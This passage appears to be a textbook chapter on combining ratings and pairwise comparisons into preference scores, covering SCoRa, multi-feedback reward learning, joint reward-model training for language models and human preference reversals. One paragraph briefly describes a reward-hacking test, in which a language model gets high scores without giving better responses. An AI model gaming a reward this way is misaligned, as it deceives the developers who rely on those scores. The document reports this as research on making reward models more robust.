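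A point in a comparison may also differ in size from a point in a rating. If it is worth only half as much, scores of 7 for water, 5 for soda and 5.5 for juice match all four answers exactly. But the conversion rate is a fourth unknown, so the model has as many unknowns as answers, and the perfect fit is again no evidence that the model is right.

### Adding up the answers instead

A simpler method turns each answer into points and adds them up. For example, each comparison could give half a point to the preferred drink and take half a point from the other. Suppose a person prefers juice to water and to soda, and prefers water to soda, tea, and coffee. Juice has two wins, for a total of 1. Water has three wins and one loss, so its total is also 1. The two drinks tie, although the person preferred juice when comparing them directly. If the person then says they prefer water to milk, water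 moves ahead of juice only because the analyst asked about it more often and compared it with drinks the person likes less.

Adding also counts the same information twice. After the first two answers, juice is 1 point above soda. The third answer, juice over soda, already follows from the first two, but it widens the gap to 2 points.

A joint fit instead treats each answer as evidence about a gap. If every stated preference means a gap of 1, least squares puts water at 0, juice at 0.67, soda at −0.67, and tea and coffee at −1. Juice is now above water. The gap between juice and soda is 1.33, between the 2 points that the first two answers together imply and the 1 point that the direct comparison gives. A preference for water over milk would put milk at −1 and leave the other drinks where they are.

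Ratings make adding even harder. If someone rated water at 7 on two occasions, it would get 14 points. Averaging the ratings would prevent this, but the analyst would still have to decide how many rating points a won comparison is worth. A statistical model can determine this by describing how each kind of answer arises from the same score.

### Ratings as comparisons with a reference point

The model by Fageot and colleagues, called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), treats a rating as a comparison between the item and a fictive item. The fictive item's score is the reference point, the level that the person treats as neutral. The model gives these probabilities for a comparison answer x and a rating y:

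P(x) ∝ f(x) · exp(x · (r_i − r_j))

P(y) ∝ g(y) · exp(y · (r_i − r_0))

Here r_i and r_j are latent scores, r_0 is the reference point, and ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant chosen so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The function f describes how often the person would give each answer if the two options had equal scores, and g does the same for an item at the reference point. The exponential shifts probability towards higher or lower answers as the gap grows between the two scores, or between the item's score and the reference point.

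If the only possible answers are +½ and −½, and both are equally likely at a gap of zero, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work the same way, so a drink that scores 1 above the reference point gets a thumbs up 73% of the time. On a three-point scale of −1, 0 and 1, with all three ratings equally common at the reference point, the same drink gets those ratings 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. The analyst has to choose f and g in advance. SCoRa estimates one reference point for the ratings, whereas a model with cut-points also estimates the size of each step on the scale.

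To fit the model, the analyst minimizes a loss with four parts:

loss = Σ r_i² / (2σ²) + r_0² / (2σ_0²) + Σ [K_f(r_i − r_j) − x(r_i − r_j)] + Σ [K_g(r_i − r_0) − y(r_i − r_0)]

The first two parts are priors, under which the scores and the reference point are probably near zero. A smaller σ makes this assumption stronger. The third part is a sum over the comparisons, and the fourth is a sum over the ratings. The terms K_f and K_g make the probabilities add up to 1.

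K_f and K_g curve upwards as functions of the gap, and subtracting a straight line doesn't change that, so a sum of these terms can't have two separate low points. It could still be flat at the bottom, because the gaps don't change when all the scores and the reference point shift together. The priors curve upwards in every direction, so adding them gives the loss exactly one lowest point. This holds even if the person has answered nothing, in which case every score is zero.

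The priors also determine where zero falls on the scale. In the basic version with equal prior variances, the estimated scores and the reference point always add up to zero. Suppose juice scores 2, water 1 and soda −1, and the reference point is −2. Soda's score is negative but above the reference point, so the model predicts that the person will rate it favorably. To tell whether someone likes a drink, we therefore have to compare its score with the reference point, not with zero.

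Fageot and colleagues prove two further properties. The first is monotonicity. If a person changes a comparison in juice's favor, the estimated gap between juice and the other drink can't move against juice, and if they raise their rating of juice, its lead over the reference point can't shrink. The second is that a new answer moves the estimate towards that answer. If the model expects a rating of 0.6 for juice and the person gives 0.4, juice moves closer to the reference point, even though 0.4 is a favorable rating. A method that added up points would have raised juice's total. These guarantees cover only the two things in the question, so they don't rule out odd effects on a third drink.

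Resilience limits the damage from wrong or malicious answers. Adding, removing or changing one answer can move the estimates by no more than a fixed amount, and ten such changes by no more than ten times that amount. But the bound is loose. With prior variances of 1 and answers between −1 and 1, it allows one answer to move the list of scores by a distance of 4, even though most scores lie between −2 and 2 under the prior. If answers can be arbitrarily large, there is no fixed limit on how far one can move the estimates. A tighter prior improves resilience, but it also pulls every score towards zero.

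### Simulations of mixed answers

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on artificial data. In the plain setting, they drew scores for 100 items from a normal distribution and simulated answers about randomly chosen items. They generated 10 to 100,000 answers, counting each rating or comparison as one, and used ratings alone, comparisons alone or an even split. They then measured how well the estimated scores correlated with the true ones. Mixing the formats brought no gain, since all three approaches gave almost the same correlation, with a slight advantage for comparisons alone. All three approached a perfect correlation as the number of answers grew.

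The researchers then looked for a setting in which it would, and changed several things:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- The scores came from a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, so a few items were far better than the rest.
- The measure of accuracy gave much more weight to the top items. An item with a score 5 points higher than another counted about 150 times as much.
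- The program collected the ratings first and used them to pick promising items to compare.

A mixture of ratings and comparisons now did best at every budget tested. The largest reported gain came from a version in which the items also fell into five known clusters, so an answer about one item gave information about others in its cluster. Each answer was yes or no, and a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With a budget of 100,000, ratings alone or comparisons alone reached a weighted correlation of around 0.6, while a mixture reached over 0.9. The exact proportions made little difference as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget.

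To test whether this gain came only from choosing the pairs cleverly, Fageot and colleagues ran a version in which comparisons also supplied the first rough estimates, with a budget of 10,000 and five-point ratings. Starting with ratings still gave the best result, with about half the budget going to each format. This supports their explanation that ratings, which each use little of the budget, quickly identify the good items, and comparisons then put those items in order.

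The setting is less realistic than it looks, though, because no single person would give so many answers. A budget of 100,000 allows 1,000 ratings of every item, or 12,500 comparisons. The researchers themselves say it seems unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of one item from the same user.

The assumptions about how much effort each kind of answer takes are also doubtful. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, people finished every task faster by choosing than by scoring. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) cites tests with people in which comparative judgments took 60% less time on average than direct ratings. The effort probably depends on the items. For a long video, most of it goes into watching, and Fageot and colleagues note that someone who has already watched two videos can compare them with little extra effort.

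Most importantly, the simulations generated both ratings and comparisons from one latent score, using the kind of formula that SCoRa assumes. They show that the method can recover such a score when it exists, but they can't show that a person's ratings and comparisons come from a single score.

### How much to trust each format

Goldberger and Rudi use a similar model to select the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or product ideas. People give either a thumbs up or down or a comparison, and each format has its own precision:

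P(i preferred to j) = Φ(β₁ · (r_i − r_j))

P(thumbs up for i) = Φ(β₀ · (r_i − r_0))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, as the sigmoid does. A smaller β means noisier answers. In ratings, the noise includes uncertainty about where the person's threshold lies.

As in the Bradley-Terry model, rescaling the scores and the noise together doesn't change any predictions, so the analyst has to fix the unit by convention. Rescaling also doesn't change the ratio of β₁ to β₀, so with enough answers the analyst can still estimate how much more precise one format is than the other.

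When there are too few answers for that, Goldberger and Rudi suggest working out the parameters from three simpler quantities: how often a comparison of two random items is correct, how often a rating of a random item is correct, and what share of items get a thumbs up. For example, if the true scores have a variance of 1, β₁ is 0.5 when comparisons are correct 70% of the time and about 1 when they are correct 80% of the time. The share of thumbs up is easy to count, but the other two quantities are harder to obtain for preferences because there is no answer key.

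Some evidence from human data suggests that ratings and comparisons need separate precisions. Goldberger and Rudi cite a 2020 study by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who found that a model with one latent score could fit both kinds of answer well, provided it let them differ in quality.

A program that uses the model also has to choose what to ask next. Goldberger and Rudi expect ratings to be more useful early on, when most random pairs would include at least one item with no chance of selection, and comparisons to be more useful later. They warn against choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove, a mistake they made at first, because it leads to too many ratings. A rating carries information about the average score of the whole pool, so it reduces the uncertainty about every item, but a higher average doesn't change which items are best.

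They solve this by measuring uncertainty relative to a cutoff that moves with the scores. This suits a program that must select exactly three drinks, but the extra ratings would be useful for a program that may recommend nothing.

### Several kinds of feedback in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also combined ratings and comparisons with other kinds of feedback to train programs that control simulated robots and vehicles. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) studied six kinds of feedback in ten environments: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations of good behavior, corrections of poor behavior, descriptions that score a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups.

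The researchers simulated all the feedback from each environment's known reward. They produced ratings by dividing the range of rewards into ten equal bins, and comparisons by picking the clip with the higher reward, leaving out nearly equal pairs. They then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, with 10,000 clips or groups of situations in each data set, and trained an agent to get a high score from each model.

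Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions were generally the best kinds of feedback, but demonstrations did best in one swimming task. Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent would perform. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward.

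To combine the formats, Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, in one version giving more weight to models that were more certain. In a running task called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single format. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. This method is closer to adding up separate answers than to fitting one model to all the formats, since each model learned its own scores before they were averaged.

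*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward to comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, which are moments when a supervisor interrupts the agent. Each format has its own formula for the probability of an answer given the reward. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and ratings follow a model with cut-points. A neural network estimates the reward for each situation and action, and how uncertain that estimate is. Training adjusts the network to raise the joint probability of all the feedback.

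The table gives the average performance over ten runs in six tasks. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than acting at random, and 100 means it did as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons and ratings | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 41 | 92 | 100 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80 | 59 | 82 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 60 | 90 | 95 |
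| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 48 | 57 | 73 | 94 |

Using comparisons and ratings together worked better than using either alone in four tasks, tied with ratings alone in CartPole, and did worse than ratings alone in Acrobot. However, the combination also had twice as much feedback. In the grid tasks, for example, it had 64 comparisons and 64 ratings, while each format alone had 64 answers.

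Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with the same total number of answers for every combination. In the three control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single format. In the grid tasks, collecting all the answers in one informative format was often better than dividing them among several. So the benefit of mixing is smaller than it appears in the table and depends on the task.

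The case for a joint fit over averaging is stronger. Averaging separately trained reward models scored 55 on the grid with a cliff, 47 on the grid with a trap and 60 in LunarLander, while the joint fit with all four formats scored 100, 95 and 94. Separate models can put their rewards on different scales, and averaging them then gives some formats more influence than others for no good reason.

Baur and colleagues say that their method avoids choosing weights for the formats by hand. The formula has no such weights, but the noise settings have the same effect. Setting a higher noise level for comparisons reduces their influence on the model, just as a larger expected error reduced the influence of an answer in the drink example.

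To test the effect of a wrong setting, Baur and colleagues generated comparisons that were noisier than the model assumed. In the grid with rare rewards, a model trained only on comparisons fell from 80 to 20, while the model trained on all four formats fell only from 100 to 90. Mistakes about demonstrations did more harm, reducing the four-format model to 50. Because that model was also trained on three other formats, the test doesn't show whether ratings alone would have made up for misjudged comparisons. Baur and colleagues list as a limitation that all their feedback was simulated, as it was in the work by Metz and colleagues.

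### Ratings and comparisons for language models

HelpSteer2 is a set of about 20,000 responses that people rated on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human preferences between the same responses, so language-model developers could train on ratings, preferences or both.

A model can use both formats by learning something different from each. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a reward model called ArmoRM that first learns from ratings to score each attribute, then learns from comparisons how much each attribute should count towards the total. Decision analysts divide the work in a similar way.

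Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, train on both formats at the same time. One neural network turns a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A first output layer, or head, turns the embedding into an overall score, and a second head turns it into a score for each attribute. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

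loss = −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected) + Σ (predicted attribute score − rating)²

The first part uses comparisons and the second uses ratings, and the two parts can use different responses. Both parts adjust the same embedding, so ratings can improve the network's overall score and comparisons can improve its attribute scores.

The connection here is looser than in SCoRa because there are two kinds of score. The loss allows a response to have a high overall score and low attribute scores. Ratings also don't set a neutral level for the overall score, which still depends only on differences. The balance between the two parts of the loss is partly arbitrary. If the developers doubled all the numbers on the rating scale, the squared errors would be four times as large, and ratings would count for more.

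Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including that the two kinds of score tend to rise together in the data, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. But a response with a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't necessarily have a higher average. One response could have a minimum of 3 and an actual average of 3.5, while another has a minimum of 2 and an actual average of 6.

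RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Training a small model jointly on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the accuracy of its overall score on this benchmark from 64.2% to 71.0%. Most of the gain came from questions about safety, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. With 400,000 comparisons and a larger set of ratings, the overall score's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.8%. The language model GPT produced the larger set of ratings, so only the first result uses human ratings.

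The attribute scores improved more. In a 7-billion-parameter model, their average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.0% to 79.9% when the researchers added 40,000 comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings. We would expect this if ratings are scarce and comparisons are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues also emphasize that their 7-billion-parameter model beat a model ten times its size trained on the same ratings, but the margin was only 89.0% to 88.8%, and the smaller model had the extra comparisons.

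Another test concerned reward hacking, in which a language model finds ways to get high scores without giving better responses. The researchers sampled up to 405 responses to a prompt, picked the one that the model being tested scored highest, and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. The prompts came from a different source than the training data. As the number of samples grew, the responses chosen with the jointly trained model kept improving. When the researchers instead trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings and combined their scores, the results were worse than with comparisons alone. Both versions used the same data, so joint training made the difference. However, people might have disagreed with the stronger model's evaluations.

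### The assumptions behind a joint fit

SCoRa, MAVRL and Goldberger and Rudi's model all assume that the same latent score determines both comparisons and ratings. This assumption fails if the two kinds of question are about different things. For example, if the person compared water with soda by overall preference but gave ratings only for enjoyment, the fitted gap of 3.33 would describe neither.

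These models also need a stable reference point. Perhaps the person rated soda on a day when they felt generous and gave everything 2 points more than usual. Soda would then be a 3 on the scale they used for water, which agrees with the comparison, and juice would be 4 instead of 5.33. Goldberger and Rudi treat these shifts as part of the noise in ratings. This works if the reference point moves at random. But if someone becomes steadily more generous while going through a list, the items at the end will get scores that are too high.

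Finally, the analyst has to know how noisy each format is, or have enough answers to estimate it. The four answers about drinks are far too few for that, and the analyst can't tell from them which assumption has failed. Repeating the questions would help, because random errors should change from one occasion to the next. If the person again put water 4 points above soda in the comparison and only 2 points above it in the ratings, noise would become a less likely explanation.

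## When one person's comparisons and ratings disagree

Suppose a person judges two chatbot answers by accuracy and detail, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Answer A gets 9 for accuracy and 3 for detail, while answer B gets 6 and 9. When the person compares the two, they weight accuracy at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, so they prefer A, with 7.8 points to B's 6.6. When they rate each answer on its own, they weight accuracy and detail equally, so B gets 7.5 and A gets 6.

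No single score per answer fits both the comparison and the ratings, because A would have to score higher than B to explain the comparison and lower to explain the ratings. If the person also said that A was better by 1.2 points, a least-squares fit would put A at 6.9 and B at 6.6, almost a tie, although the person had a clear favorite in each format. Asking the person again would not help, because their responses contain no random error.

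A scores 3 points higher than B on accuracy and 6 points lower on detail, so A wins whenever accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight. The comparison and the ratings disagree only because accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight in one and less in the other. An answer that was better on both attributes would win in either format, so we should expect disagreements mainly when each answer is better on a different attribute.

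### Choosing bets and pricing them

The best-known contradictions of this kind come from gambling. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had people choose between two bets and later price each one. Each pair had a safe bet, with a good chance of a small win, and a risky bet, with a smaller chance of a large win. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. People often chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher, a pattern known as preference reversal.

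In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets. About an hour later, the researchers asked them to imagine owning a ticket for each bet and to name the lowest price they would sell it for. In the second, the researchers asked for the highest price participants would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. The table shows how often participants' prices contradicted their choices, with separate figures for choices of the safe bet and of the risky bet.

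| Experiment | People | Price | Chose safe, priced risky higher | Chose risky, priced safe higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment made careless answers unlikely. Participants made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before the last one. They also could not gain by exaggerating a price. A spin of the wheel set an offer for the bet, and participants sold the bet for that amount if it was at least as high as their price. Otherwise they played the bet. Their price therefore affected whether they sold but not how much they were paid.

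The preferences that reversed were also fairly strong. In the first experiment, participants marked the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the average strength was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for its other features. A choice has no natural starting point, so the prize has less influence on it. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this explanation. The larger the risky bet's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the risky bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). Participants chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the risky bet had the larger loss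 and 34% when it had the smaller one, but losses had no such effect on prices.

A price is a number given to one option, but it is not the same as a rating. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mostly on the chances of winning, as choices do, while prices depend mostly on the amounts. So the experiments don't show that people would contradict their choices if they rated bets from 1 to 10. Prices may depend more on the amounts because both are in dollars. A program that asks how much someone would pay for a drink could have a similar problem if the question makes them think of what drinks usually cost.

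Economists were skeptical of the psychologists' findings. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit those findings as applied to economics, but they found reversals too. When people chose the safe bet, they reversed 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. That increase may come from how reversals were measured, because if real money makes fewer people choose the safe bet, a larger share of those who still choose it may have done so by mistake. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals survived all of Grether and Plott's variations, although Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals became about equally common in both directions.

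A reversal could mean that people's preferences form a cycle, or that they misprice one of the bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, distinguished these explanations by adding a sure amount of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3 and the risky bet at $6. They then choose between each bet and $4. If they prefer the $4 to the risky bet, $6 was too high a price. If they prefer the safe bet to the $4, $3 was too low. If they prefer the risky bet to the $4 and the $4 to the safe bet, their choices form a cycle.

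About 66% of the reversals came from overpricing the risky bet alone, 6% from underpricing the safe bet alone, and 18% from both. Only 10% came from cycles, which a preference model can't represent with latent scores. One set of scores could represent most of these people's choices, but representing their prices would require a different set.

### Weights that change with the question

The example with answers A and B uses an explanation that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They argue that the weight of an attribute depends on how people have to respond. For two attributes, we can write the score of option i in format f as:

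score(i, f) = w₁(f) · x₁(i) + w₂(f) · x₂(i)

An option's attribute levels x₁ and x₂ are the same in every format, but the weights w₁ and w₂ can change.

In one of their problems, about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year, and a government can adopt one of two safety programs. Program X would reduce deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and program Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When participants chose between the programs, 67% picked X.

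Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally good. Suppose someone says that X would be as good as Y if it cost $30 million. That makes X too expensive at $55 million, so the answer implies a preference for Y. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

People thus gave more weight to deaths when they chose than when they matched. The researchers found the same pattern for whichever attribute people considered most important, and called it the prominence effect. One possible reason is that "it saves more lives" is a good enough argument for a choice, whereas matching requires people to work out how many dollars a life is worth to them. The opening example has the same structure, with accuracy as the prominent attribute.

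This finding also affects the questions analysts use to measure trade-offs. In both matching and choosing, the person compares two options at once, so using only comparisons doesn't guarantee that the weights stay the same.

### Seeing options together or alone

Seeing options side by side may also change how people judge them, even if they give the same kind of answer. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked how much people would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

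People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was intact and $20 if it was torn. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Everyone gave a price, so the difference came from whether people saw one dictionary or both.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When the two books are side by side, people can compare the number of entries. Similarly, "12 grams of sugar" may mean little to someone who rates a soda on its own but a great deal if the soda beside it has 30.

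A comparison differs from two separate ratings in both the kind of response (a choice or a score) and the setting (options seen together or separately). When people rate two options side by side, only the setting differs from separate ratings. The 58% inconsistency between side-by-side and separate scores, described in the first section, therefore points to the setting, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was noise.

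### Ratings and rankings of chatbot answers

The main experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* compared separate ratings of answers with choices between two answers, where annotators could also call the two equal. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences and checked them against the choices for 500 pairs judged by people and about 42,000 judged by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
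|---|---|---|
| Both formats agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| The formats gave opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for the model. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures.) Most of the disagreements were ties. About 80% of the answers were rated above 4, so most ratings fell on just three points of the scale, and people's ratings tied 41% of the time. On such a coarse scale, a person can give two answers the same rating and still prefer one of them.

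The model's ties in comparisons arose differently. The model was told to pick one answer or the other. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs. The model's ties therefore reflect its sensitivity to order rather than a judgment that the answers were equally good.

Among pairs without ties, ratings and comparisons gave opposite preferences 34% of the time for people and 38% for the model. That is still a lot, since unrelated answers would conflict about half the time.

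However, the human figures don't show that individuals contradicted themselves. Thirteen people gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons, so some of the disagreement came from differences between people. The researchers also measured how often one person's comparison agreed with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side gave a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agreed 63.1% of the time. The two formats therefore agreed with each other about as well as people using a single format did. Both figures are low, since random answers with the same frequencies would score about 55%.

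The format may still affect people's answers. The table combines three people's answers in each format, which removes some of the noise, whereas the 62.7% figure compares three people's answers with one person's. If the format made no difference, we would expect agreement in the table to be somewhat higher than agreement between people, not the same.

The researchers found that inconsistent pairs also had closer ratings, which noise could explain. They also suggest that annotators attend to different qualities in each format. In one example, the people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who rated them penalized the dense answer for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which annotators rate dense answers higher and pay more attention to accuracy when comparing. The evidence is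 too limited to show which qualities matter more in each format.

The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, on 553 prompts. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate, compared with picking an answer at random.

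| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |

The reward model trained on comparisons did better when people compared answers, and the one trained on ratings did better when people rated them. But the ratings-trained model's advantage was only 0.7 points, equivalent to about four prompts, so it's safer to conclude that the benefit of training on comparisons mostly disappeared when people gave ratings. The researchers found a similar pattern after converting the training ratings into comparisons, so the difference in training formulas probably doesn't explain it. A developer who trains and tests on comparisons could therefore see a large improvement that users reading one answer at a time would hardly notice.

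*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a language model acting as a judge can be misled in each format. Adding features that the judge favors but that don't improve an answer, such as a more assertive tone, flipped about 35% of its pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by its separate scores. Separate scores therefore seem more robust to this kind of manipulation, but a coarse scale can also miss real improvements that are too small to change the score.

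### Telling noise from a format effect

To tell whether a person's comparisons and ratings really disagree, we need to know how often the person answers the same question differently within one format. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this for comparisons. The researchers asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the questions over ten sessions in two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features between sessions to make it harder for people to recognize a question and repeat their earlier answer.

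In the larger study, which analyzed answers from 52 participants, people gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy questions and 86 to 88% of the time on the three hard ones, where participants also disagreed with each other. Only five people never changed an answer. Changed answers took longer on average, so haste was probably not the main cause. People also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict.

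If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will agree 76% of the time. An analyst who asked once in each format would therefore see the answers disagree on 24% of such questions even if the format had no effect.

The solution is to ask about the same options twice in each format. Let p be the probability that the person picks A in a comparison, and q the probability that their ratings put A above B. If there are no ties and each answer is independent of the others, the chances of disagreement are:

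two comparisons: 2p(1 − p)

two sets of ratings: 2q(1 − q)

one comparison and one set of ratings: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average disagreement rate within each format from the disagreement rate between formats leaves (p − q)². This excess is zero if the person favors A equally often in both formats (p = q), however noisy their answers are.

| p | q | Comparisons disagree | Ratings disagree | Formats disagree | Excess |
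|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 18% | 42% | 34% | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 32% | 74% | 49 points |

Suppose a person picks A over B with probability p when comparing them, and rates A higher with probability q. If p and q are both 0.8, about a third of the answers conflict, but noise explains all of the conflict. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the person favors A in both formats but less consistently when rating, so one latent score with more noise for ratings would fit. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, they favor A in comparisons and B in ratings, which no single score can explain.

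Nobody would answer one question often enough to measure p and q exactly, but the analyst can ask about many pairs, twice in each format, and average the disagreement rates. They should also vary which format comes first. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants always chose before they named prices, so a general change in attitude over the session could have added to the reversals. If people remember their answers and repeat them, within-format disagreement will look too low and the format effect too large. Spacing the questions out reduces this effect of memory, but the person's tastes may change over weeks.

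Simple errors can't explain the direction of the disagreement in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. If errors cause someone to misreport their preference less than half the time in each format, the majority should favor the same bet in both. But people chose the safe bet 51%, 53% and 57% of the time and gave it the higher price only 12%, 39% and 30% of the time.

More complicated errors might explain the reversals. People can easily overprice a 33% chance of $16, but they are unlikely to price a 99% chance of $4 much above its average value. Collins and James argue that reversals result from the response format combined with random variation in choices. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) also allowed for random variation, and found that people's choices and valuations were each quite regular but seemed to involve different mental processes. On this evidence, noise accounts for some reversals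 between choices and prices but not for the main pattern. *Peering Through Preferences* doesn't settle whether noise explains disagreements between ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers, because its experiment didn't have the same people repeat their answers in both formats.

### Ways to handle the disagreement

The simplest response is to use only one format. A developer can choose the one that resembles how people will use the result. Comparisons seem appropriate if a program offers three drinks and the user picks one, while ratings better suit a chatbot that gives a single answer, which the user will judge alone. But even then, ratings can miss what the user needs. In the music dictionary example, a buyer who never sees a larger dictionary may be happy with 10,000 entries and still fail to find the ones they need.

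Researchers can also choose a format by testing which one best expresses values they already know. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, taught participants another person's values and asked them to act on that person's behalf. The participants rated options, chose between them, and adjusted them until they were equally good. Each method had strengths and weaknesses, but ratings were quick and followed the known values well. This is evidence for ratings, although applying values one has just learned may be easier than working out one's own.

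An analyst can also keep both formats and fit separate weights for each, as in the contingent weighting formula. For the opening example, the model would learn weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for comparisons and 0.5 and 0.5 for ratings, and predict every answer. This requires more data because two answers about A and B can't determine the weights. The person has to judge many options with different mixtures of accuracy and detail. The analyst also has to know which attributes matter. If people compare options partly by tone and the model has no measure of tone, it may attribute the effect of tone to detail.

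Developers could change how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with comparisons of short clips from a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. One preference model assumes people prefer the clip that earns more points, and another assumes they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the vehicle's decisions give up fewer points compared with the best possible ones. Their predictions differ when, for example, one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal and the other heads straight for the goal but doesn't arrive before the clip ends.

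The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then trained some participants to compare clips by points and others to compare them by regret. Each group had ten people. Both kinds of training made the answers fit the intended model significantly better than an untrained group's answers did. However, a better fit didn't always lead to a better reward model. Compared with reward models based on untrained answers, those based on answers after regret training produced near-optimal driving more often, but those based on answers after points training did worse.

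Training carried over less reliably to a new game with different rules. People trained to count points still did so, but regret training had no measurable effect on how well people's answers fit the regret model. The regret-trained group reported more trouble concentrating, and the untrained group's answers already fit the regret model fairly well.

Changing the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards the points model. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move answers towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of comparing clips significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

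This method makes sense when everyone knows what the answers should express, as they did here because the researchers had taught them the scoring rules. It is riskier when the purpose is to find out what someone wants. Teaching the person in the opening example to weigh accuracy and detail equally would make their comparisons agree with their ratings, but only by replacing the weights they had used for comparisons. That agreement would not be evidence that equal weights were right. Rewording a question can also change its subject, as "prefer" and "enjoy" did for drinks.

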